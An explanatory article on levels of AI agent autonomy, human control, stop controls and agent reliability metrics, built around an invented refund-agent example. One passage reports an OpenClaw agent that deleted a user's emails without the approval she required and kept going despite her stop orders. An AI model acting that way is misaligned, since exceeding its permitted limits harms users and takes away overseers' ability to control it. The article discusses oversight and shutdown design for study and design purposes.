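# AI autonomy and its relationship to safety, reliability and accountability in human-computer interaction research

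## What autonomy means for an AI system

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which the people who build or run it let it act without human involvement. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one has little autonomy, while a program that reads a company's email and pays the invoices before anyone arrives at work has a great deal. Autonomy matters for safety, reliability and accountability because a person who takes no part in an action cannot catch a mistake in it beforehand and may struggle to explain the action afterwards.

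Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computing systems and how to design those systems for them. IEEE's short reference entry *Human computer interaction* dates the field's beginnings to the mid-1970s, at the intersection of computer science, cognitive psychology, human factors engineering and graphic design. Human factors, the study of people working with machines, is older. Grudin (2012), in *A Moving Target*, traces it to time-and-motion studies of factory work and to the Second World War, when simple flaws in aircraft controls and escape hatches caused thousands of casualties. Pilots and assembly-line workers could not choose their equipment, so the researchers who studied them mainly sought fast, reliable performance from trained operators. Much of HCI, by contrast, developed around people who can close a program they dislike. The two fields overlap, and Grudin counts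 human factors as one of four disciplines within HCI, broadly defined. Human factors researchers built the early scales of autonomy, and HCI researchers built the one that several recent frameworks for AI agents have adopted.

### Autonomy and the words around it

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. That involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. On this view, an agent's autonomy is a design choice.

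Not everyone uses the word "autonomy" that way. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even of "agent". OpenAI's definition covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that asks permission before every step would hardly qualify. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as a system's capacity to operate without external guidance, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as something people grant. The latter sense is more useful for questions of safety and accountability, since an organisation can withdraw a permission quickly but cannot so easily change what a model is able to do. Neither sense implies that the system has a will. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI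 Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, state that by autonomy they mean only operation without a human in the loop.

System autonomy is easy to confuse with four other things.

Automation concerns which jobs a machine does, while autonomy concerns how far it does them without human intervention. *Automation*, a textbook chapter (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), uses a long-standing definition of automation as a device or system that accomplishes, fully or in part, a function that a human operator used to carry out or conceivably could. A spell checker that underlines errors automates the search for them, but it has almost no autonomy because the writer must select each word and pick the correction.

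Capability is how well a system can do a task, regardless of how much freedom people give it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still get a manager's approval first. They work at ExxonMobil, where they rated one of the company's own data-engineering agents as highly capable but deliberately permitted it a lower level of autonomy, citing risk, reversibility and the organisation's readiness.

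Agency is harder to define, and some writers treat it as a synonym for autonomy. Feng and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" loosely means whatever prompts an action. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define agency more practically as what a system can perceive and affect, given its tools and the information it can reach. They describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor watches only for exceptions. It has high autonomy but low agency, because it can read outside sources but cannot alter any official record. Their example of low autonomy and high agency is a tool that updates databases and sends formal notices, but only when an operator triggers each step.

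Human autonomy is a person's ability to act on their own values and decisions, and it has its own literature in HCI. The same system autonomy can support one person's decision and hinder another's. For example, software that translates any text into Spanish without asking its user anything helps a Spanish-speaking traveller who wants to read a sign, but it gets in the way of a student who has decided to practise the language.

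### Ten levels, then four functions

The best-known scale of machine autonomy came from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control remote submersibles, especially their manipulators and sensors, during search and recovery. They proposed ten levels for dividing the work between operator and computer. Hornbæk and colleagues present the scale as follows.

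| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a selection |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a set time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
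| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The scale uses a single number to describe both who decides and how much the person is told. Up to level 4, the computer only advises. If the operator doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say in advance, and the levels differ in how much the person is told.

Engineers later complained that the scale gave them no guidance on how to design a system. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was meant to counter the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and was never intended to guide design.

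Another weakness of the scale was that it gave a whole machine one number, although a machine may do some parts of a job alone and other parts hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These follow a simple model of a human operator, who senses, perceives, decides and responds. Hornbæk and colleagues give the examples of a radar that moves its own sensor to lock on to a target, which automates some of the gathering, and a display that projects a trend from past readings, which automates some of the analysis. Deciding differs from analysing because it requires assumptions, stated or not, about how harmful or valuable each outcome would be. A cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid the ground,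 but leaves the pilot free to ignore it, may be at level 4 for deciding. One that takes control when the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long it waits and what it tells the pilot.

A hypothetical shop runs a refund agent that can read orders, issue refunds and email customers. The shop might let the agent look up every order and compare the delivery date with the promised date without asking anyone, but have it only recommend refunds, leaving the decision and payment to a clerk. Separate ratings would show that gathering and analysing information are highly automated while deciding and acting are nearly manual, whereas the single scale would require one number for the whole arrangement. Under the 2000 model, designers first ask how a given level of automation for each function affects the performance of the people involved, and then how reliable the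 automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong outcome would be.

Researchers still use both scales for comparison. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels for software teams and matches each to a range on the older ten-level scale. An AI agent that carries out assigned tasks within fixed boundaries falls at about 5 or 6 on that scale.

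### Five levels named for the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level can be chosen freely, they use the same model, tools, computer and request (for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at all five levels and change only the user's role.

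The same can be done with the refund agent once the user is defined. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which in a shop could mean the customer who writes in. But a customer who exchanges ten messages with the agent has not supervised it on the shop's behalf, so the user here is a clerk who gives the agent the week's queue. The model and the three tools stay the same throughout, and all the figures are invented.

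At level 1 the clerk is the **operator**. She plans the work, and the agent acts only when she calls on it or approves what it proposes. She opens each of the 1,000 requests, decides what the customer should get, and tells the agent to fetch the order or refund $30. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work, where a mistake by the agent would have serious consequences.

At level 2, the user is a **collaborator** who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The design must give them a shared view of progress and let either hand control to the other. She handles 300 damage claims herself, leaves 700 late deliveries to the agent, and can rewrite its half-finished email or take over any case partway through.

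At Level 3, she is a **consultant**. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks her for expertise and preferences, such as whether the shop treats crushed packaging as damage. She therefore needs a way to give more detailed feedback than yes or no. She can send instructions and have a reply redone, but she may no longer be able to fix the work herself.

The **approver** at level 4 hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone because it has failed, lacks a password, or has reached an action that needs her consent. She controls it through approval prompts, which ask her to allow a specific action before it happens, and by setting in advance what triggers them. For example, she might ask to see every refund above $200, which could mean 40 requests a week. The agent now asks her to approve or reject a decision it has already made, such as a $240 refund, whereas at level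 3 it asked open questions, such as what the shop's packaging policy should be.

At level 5 the user is an **observer**. She can read the agent's activity log and shut the agent down with an emergency off switch, but she cannot correct individual cases. If a payment fails, the agent tries other ways until one works. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions in closed test environments and where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

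The clerk's decisions fall from 1,000 a week at one end of the scale to none at the other, while the agent's ability to judge refunds stays the same. The main strength of the five levels is that they separate autonomy from ability in this way. However, they classify the formal arrangement, which may differ from what people do in practice. If the clerk approves all 40 large refunds unread, the agent is still classed as level 4, but the refunds are paid as they would be at level 5. In discussing safety tests, Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that earns it alone.

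Other frameworks have quickly adopted the scale, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the same five roles and requires stricter governance at higher levels. Safin and Balta adapt the roles for public offices, but their observer "can intervene", while the original observer can only shut the system off. The meaning of "level 5" therefore depends on which framework is being used.

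### Two hard cases

Feng and colleagues themselves give an awkward example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums without supervision. Judged by the user's role, it belongs at or near level 5, alongside an agent that files contracts unattended, yet it is hard to see what damage it could do.

The scale measures human involvement correctly here but leaves out consequences, and Zheng and colleagues criticize it for offering no systematic way to reason about them. Their own proposal handles the calculator no better. They rate a system's capability first and use that rating to cap its permission level. In their table, a simple tool that returns results when called is limited to the lowest permission level, at which a person starts every task. Read literally, this would forbid the harmless calculator from running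 by itself, although they also allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope.

Safin and Balta do better by adding a second scale, for agency. It rises from reasoning over supplied text, through safe local tools and read-only access to outside sources, to changes that are easy to reverse and finally to changes that are hard to reverse, in which they include payments. The calculator agent scores high on autonomy and near the bottom on agency. The refund agent reaches the top of the agency scale at all five of its autonomy levels because it can always pay out money. They add that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorises it. A refund is just as hard to recover whether or not the clerk approved it.

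Even the calculator's low score depends on how its answers are used. If a payroll program pays out whatever figure the agent returns, an error in a sum means someone is paid the wrong salary. An assessor has to look at the connected system, because the agent can affect more than its single tool suggests.

Ordinary commercial products are the other hard case. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the five levels to agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that most operate across a range of levels. Within a single chat interface, ChatGPT Agent could do anything from answering questions (level 1) to acting on websites by itself (level 4), though it needed approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, operated at levels 1 to 3 while a person was configuring an agent and at level 5 once that agent ran on automatic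 triggers. Breeze asked for approval by default, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without it.

No single autonomy level fits such products, which causes problems beyond labelling. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of a chat interface may not anticipate which request will trigger a consequential action. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far an agent might go, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

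The sensible fix is to stop assigning autonomy levels to products. Hasan and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy depends on the task, the context and the rules by which people and agents work together. They divide it into four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how the collaboration is organised. Their proposal is conceptual and illustrated on one multi-agent tool for analysing software requirements, so it does not establish that organisations can apply the scheme consistently. The underlying idea agrees with Safin and Balta's account of individual steps. A fixed approval point moves an agent towards level 4 at that step, and removing it moves the agent towards level 5. Escalation, in which the agent stops and hands a question to a person, lowers the level only for that case.

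With the $200 rule in place, the shop's agent is at level 4 for 40 refund requests a week and close to level 5 for the other 960. "Level 4" is a fair description of the product, but it poorly describes how the agent handles most customers' requests.

A level of autonomy, even one assigned step by step, does not determine whether the arrangement is a good one, which depends on four further properties. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it should across repeated runs and changed conditions, such as whether the agent treats the same late parcel the same way on Monday and on Friday. Safety is the degree to which harm stays rare and limited, including when the system fails. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome, such as a wrongly refused refund, and bear its consequences. Human oversight is the work of monitoring,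 approving, correcting or stopping a system while or after it acts, which the clerk does at the shop.

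## Does more autonomy mean less human control?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls it one-dimensional thinking to assume that people lose whatever control a machine gains, and admits that his own textbook had repeated this idea. Scales of automation levels encourage it. Each step above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale leaves the operator with less say or less information. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars runs from 0, where the driver controls everything, to 5, where the car drives itself in every situation. Sheridan has since criticised the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as unsuited to their context (Canellas and Haga, 2020). A designer who starts from such a scale will tend to ask how far up it a product should go, and to assume that each step reduces the user's control.

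For a single decision, more autonomy for the system does mean less control for the person. If the shop's refund agent has the final say on whether a customer gets $240 back, the clerk does not. But few tasks consist of one decision, and a person can control an outcome without taking part in the work. A resident who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and forgets about it for a month takes no part in running the boiler, yet the house stays at the temperature she chose. System autonomy by definition reduces a person's involvement, but whether it also reduces their control, meaning their power to determine what the system does, depends on the design and on the people who use it.

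### The 1997 debate

In HCI, the dispute goes back to two conference debates in early 1997 between Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a screen, and moving a slider for length or year changed the display within a tenth of a second. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some unexpected lines of dots turned out to be people arrested on the same day in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. He argued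 that people who can see and predict what their software does will feel in control of it and take responsibility for the results.

Maes replied that people already had too much to keep track of and had to delegate, since the Web changed constantly and many of its new users had no training. Her group built agents that learned a user's habits and acted on their own initiative. In Kasbah, a system for trading second-hand goods, a seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. The agent would then haggle alone. Maes accepted that this meant giving up some control, much as a car owner lets a mechanic work out the details of a repair.

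Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting adaptive algorithms "below the table", provided that users could still predict what the software would do, just as a driver knows that pressing the accelerator will move the car, whatever adjustments the engine makes. They still disagreed about how much users need to foresee. Shneiderman wanted people to know what each action would produce, whereas a seller using Kasbah knew only the limits within which the agent would bargain. Maes also deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. The refund agent works within limits, as Kasbah did, but it pays out money that the shop may never recover.

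At the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Someone was photographing the event with that camera, and most of the pictures came out blurred. The photographer did not know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman thought the blame might lie partly with himself for not explaining this, partly with the photographer, and partly with the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

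### Two dimensions instead of one

In 2020, Shneiderman used the camera as an example again, this time of a success. His framework puts computer automation on one axis and human control on the other. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to intervene. Cycling and playing the piano are the reverse, because people do them for their own sake. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. For complex tasks in changing conditions, he wants designs that are high on both.

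He starts from the belief that people and computers differ in kind, so a computer's sensors and algorithms can extend what a person does without replacing the person's judgement. He also believes that people remain responsible for what their machines do, and therefore need machines they can understand, predict and control.

A phone camera adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen previews the picture. The user still chooses the moment and the framing, and can touch the screen to move the focus. An elevator rider presses a button, which lights up, and watches the floor numbers change. The software coordinates several cars and keeps the doors shut between floors, and firefighters can override it.

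Shneiderman's example of pain relief after surgery is more useful, because it compares four versions of one product. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose and is low on both automation and human control. A machine that picks the dose from sensor readings adds automation but gives the patient little say, and its sensors cannot measure pain as the patient feels it. A hand trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses software to fit the dose to the patient, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps. This design is much more automated than the simple trigger, and the patient still decides when to ask for relief.

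The camera is enough to disprove the claim that automation always reduces human control. But AI agents differ from Shneiderman's examples in important ways, so those examples don't establish that an agent can combine high automation with high human control.

The camera's designers knew in advance which decisions photographers would want to keep, so they automated exposure and left framing to the photographer. An agent that chooses its own steps will face decisions that nobody listed in advance. For example, partway through a damage claim, the refund agent may have to decide whether crushed packaging counts as damage, and it may make that decision itself because nobody reserved it for the clerk.

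Elevators are also far more predictable than AI systems. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) contrasts machines such as elevators, which follow fixed rules and wait for instructions, with AI systems that can start actions themselves and behave in ways that are hard to predict. This contrast is a little overstated, since Xu concedes that current AI does not yet have all the features listed. Still, a clerk who tells an AI system to "deal with the late parcels" cannot be as certain of the result as an elevator rider who presses 5.

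The camera's preview is easier to adapt to agents. The refund agent could show the clerk a list of proposed refunds before paying any of them. Previewing is harder in longer jobs, where each step depends on what the last one returned, so there is no finished result to show in advance. Mistakes are also harder to undo, since a shop cannot unsend an email the way a photographer can delete a bad picture.

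Shneiderman's own account supports this caution. He expects computers to take more control in standardised settings, such as elevator shafts, and places complex tasks in varied settings at the research frontier. His successful examples therefore come mostly from mature products, while agents fall among the harder tasks. He also says that objective measures of control and autonomy still need to be developed, so nobody could yet check where a product belongs on his chart. Like Shneiderman, Safin and Balta use two separate scales, in their case for autonomy and for what an agent can affect, but they argue that in practice each constrains the other. People can correct fewer of an agent's errors when it works unattended, so it should have less power to do damage. Safin and Balta offer this as a qualitative sketch, and it fits the refund agent well.

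### Should designers give up levels?

Some researchers concluded that the level scales were the problem. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) responds to a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board had recommended that the department stop debating how to define the levels.

Bradshaw and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, which is close to capability, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A single scale of autonomy cannot show a mismatch between the two. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its ability justifies. When they give it less, they waste some of its ability. This happened with the early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because NASA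 feared the cost of a failure.

They also object that levels make work look like a series of handovers, when people and machines often work on the same thing at the same time. Worse, levels imply that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest unchanged. With a household robot, the owner's job becomes setting goals and monitoring progress. Similarly, a clerk who stops deciding refunds has to learn a different skill, noticing when the agent decides them badly.

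They propose designing for interdependence instead, which means working out what the person and the machine need from each other. Each should be able to observe, understand and predict what the other is doing, and the machine must respond to direction when something goes wrong. Suppose the clerk hears that one courier's drivers have gone on strike. An autonomy level would specify only whether she approves the refunds. In a system designed for interdependence, the agent would show her which couriers its decisions depend on, and she could tell it about the strike while it is working.

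Shneiderman cites these criticisms with approval but rejects the language of teamwork that comes with them, insisting that computers are not teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls that argument unresolved and takes a middle position, in which AI can be both tool and collaborator as long as people keep the final authority. On design, the two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since both want machines that people can understand, predict and redirect.

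The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises replies by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, human factors researchers who defend levels of automation. They point out that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a system's level can change during a task, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. Their best argument is that levels let researchers measure how automation affects people.

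In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe their earlier pooled analysis of 18 studies that varied the degree of automation (DOA). With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything ran normally, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when the automation failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The pattern suggests that degrees of automation are more than arbitrary labels.

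In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such data can guide design in complex workplaces. Their later study of nuclear control-room crews found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test the effect properly, because part of the plant failed while the software assisting the operators kept working. They also admit that their own 18 studies included too few professionals in realistic settings, and leave the matter open.

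Levels are therefore useful for comparing versions of one well-defined task, but they don't describe well how much control a person has over a whole system. Some designers now use them in that narrower way. *Designing by Degree* gives separate levels to different stages of decision-making on an uncrewed naval vessel, and the experts who assessed its three designs judged the mixed one the most realistic. The lumberjack effect also partly supports the one-dimensional view. More automation need not reduce control, but in many experiments people became less able to take over as automation increased.

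### What a stop button provides

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control". A person who has a control, such as a stop button, may not be able to use it in time or may not know when to use it.

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure a control exists. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow interruption through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez, a law professor, argues that a button is not enough, because stopping is a practice that also requires someone with the authority to act and evidence that they should. In February 2026, for example, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

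Users of AI agents cannot assume they have a working control. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It eventually began deleting them without asking. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue could see this on her phone but could not stop it from there, and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. She blamed the size of the inbox, which she said had forced the agent to compress its earlier conversation and lose her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had sent two differently worded orders to stop, and that other users then told her the software recognised a plain "stop". The story rests on her own posts, but it shows that knowing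 when to intervene is separate from having a working control and knowing how to use it. Yue knew when to intervene, and may have had a working control on her phone without knowing the right word for it.

Her orders went through the same conversation that the agent was processing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to put shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends that people be able to pause, redirect and reverse an agent's actions, since halting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Redirecting an agent is difficult. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six different models by interrupting them to add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Even capable agents often continued to act on outdated assumptions.

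Perez's figures suggest that missing controls are common. Two language models coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which Perez kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. The 80% probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems in general, because the data leave out systems that were stopped before they caused harm.

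Even a working control can fail if the system acts faster than people can respond. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman mentions crashes of this kind that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but adds that good trading records often let market managers repair the damage afterwards.

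Of the things people need to control an automated system, knowledge of how it works is the easiest to leave out, because its absence is not obvious. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system contributed to two fatal crashes. The manual did not describe the system, and the pilots had not been trained to switch to manual override.

More autonomy does not have to remove a control, since a designer can add a stop button at any of the five user-role levels. But it tends to reduce the time and knowledge people need to use the button well. An agent that does not wait for a person can act faster than anyone can read, and a clerk who sees only 40 of 1,000 requests a week learns little about the rest.

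Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop gives its clerk a stop button that works perfectly. At 9:00 on Monday the agent starts on the week's 1,000 requests, handling 20 a minute. One courier has changed the way it writes dates, so the agent reads 4 March as 3 April and wrongly gives a $30 refund for late delivery on one request in five. Each refund is well below the $200 that would trigger an approval prompt. When the clerk leaves a meeting at 9:30, the agent has handled 600 requests and paid out $3,600 by mistake. Pressing the button then would prevent another $2,400 in mistaken refunds.

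If the shop held every payment for an hour, she would have time to cancel all 120 wrong refunds before any money left. But she would have no reason to cancel them, because the log contains 600 entries and each wrong one shows a believable delivery date after the promised date. To notice the errors, she would need a different view of the same records, such as a count showing that refunds for one courier's parcels had risen to several times last week's number.

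## How reliable a system must be to act alone

If a shop's clerk cannot catch the refund agent's mistakes in time, the shop might look for an agent that makes so few mistakes that nobody needs to catch them. Developers usually publish an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it gets right. But two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much a shop could let them do unsupervised.

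### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose the shop tests two agents on its 1,000 weekly requests, and each gets 900 right (all the figures are invented). Agent A fails on all 100 requests that involve a foreign currency. Agent B fails on 100 requests with no pattern, and would fail on a different 100 if it handled the same requests again.

Once the shop knows A's weakness, it can send foreign-currency requests to the clerk and let A handle the other 900. No such rule exists for B. If the clerk checks 100 of B's 1,000 decisions at random, she will find about 10 of its 100 mistakes. To find them all, she has to check every decision, and then B saves her very little work.

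A's advantage depends on somebody discovering the pattern in its mistakes. Until then, a consistent mistake can be worse than an inconsistent one, because it affects every customer of one type. The misread courier dates that cost the shop $3,600 in half an hour were one such mistake.

For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control define reliability, and identified four dimensions of it, which they measure with twelve metrics.

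| Dimension | What it covers | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time under identical conditions | Five runs of one damage claim end in the same decision |
| Robustness | Whether it keeps working when tools, data formats or wording change | "My parcel never came" and "item not delivered" get the same treatment |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right | About 80% of the refunds it rates as 80% certain are correct |
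| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how badly | A mistaken payment is $5 too high, not $5,000 |

The overall reliability score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

### Scoring consistency and confidence

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and record pₜ, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. The score is

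outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

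Suppose two agents each handle ten of the shop's requests, including one in a foreign currency, ten times each. Agent A passes nine requests every time and fails the foreign-currency one every time, so every request scores 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. Agent B passes each request in nine runs out of ten, so each request scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, and the agent's consistency is also 0.64.

For predictability they use the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, turned round so that higher is better. The agent gives its confidence cᵢ, between 0 and 1, after each task, and yᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong:

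predictability = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose each agent gets nine of the ten requests right in a single run. A gives 95% confidence on those nine and 20% on the foreign one. Its squared errors are 0.0025 nine times and 0.04 once, which average 0.00625, so it scores about 0.99. B gives 90% on all ten. Its squared errors are 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, which average 0.09, so it scores 0.91.

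B is well calibrated, since it gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues call the ability to tell successes from failures discrimination, and they measure it separately. Discrimination is probably more useful than calibration for unattended work. If each agent escalated requests when its confidence was below 50%, the clerk would receive the one request A got wrong but not the one B got wrong. The combined score can also be too high for an agent that is usually right, since one that claimed certainty on all ten requests would still score 0.90.

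### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

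They ran every task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where users could change it. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, altered data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

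Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many had trouble when the researchers only reworded the request. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

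The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and an AI model judged the rule-breaking. Two design choices probably make the agents look more reliable than they are. The researchers acknowledge the first, which was to set randomness to zero, although developers may need a higher setting to get the best accuracy. The second was to run each task only five times. Five runs seldom split as evenly as the true odds, so an agent that flipped a coin on every task would average 0.2 for consistency rather than 0.

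An earlier version of the study covered 14 models. The newest models in the current version are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not measure how consistent the models of late 2026 are.

### How errors compound

These scores treat each task as a unit, but an agent completes a task in steps. To settle one refund, it may have to find the order, read the delivery date, look up the policy, work out the amount, make the payment and write to the customer. If a request takes ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten go right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At that rate, the agent would get nearly 100 of the shop's 1,000 requests wrong. An essay from the AI company TinyFish, *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, extends the calculation to about seventy steps, where the chance of success falls to about 50%.

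The usual calculation assumes that failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, but real failures often cluster. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, its overall success rate can be anywhere from 90% to 99%. It is 99% if one request in a hundred is so garbled that every step fails, while the other 99 go through perfectly. It is 90% if no request ever fails at more than one step. The usual calculation gives about 90.4%, which is close to the most pessimistic answer.

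It also assumes a single success rate for every step. TinyFish objects that no such number exists, because models with identical accuracy fail in different ways. A developer who measures each step separately with clean inputs may also overestimate how well the agent performs late in a long, muddled job.

An agent is considerably more reliable if it can correct its own errors. If it notices and repairs 80% of them before they do damage, the error rate at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and ten steps succeed about 98% of the time. Agents must already repair many of their errors, or make far fewer than one per hundred steps, because at 99% reliability per step without repairs, a 500-step job would succeed less than once in a hundred attempts.

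An agent can only repair an error that it notices and that can still be undone. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models recovered well when broken tools returned error messages or timed out. Misreading a date produces no error message, so the agent may not notice the mistake. And if an agent has already sent a refund to the wrong customer, repeating the step correctly means the shop pays twice.

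### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a chosen rate. METR hires professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for two hours.

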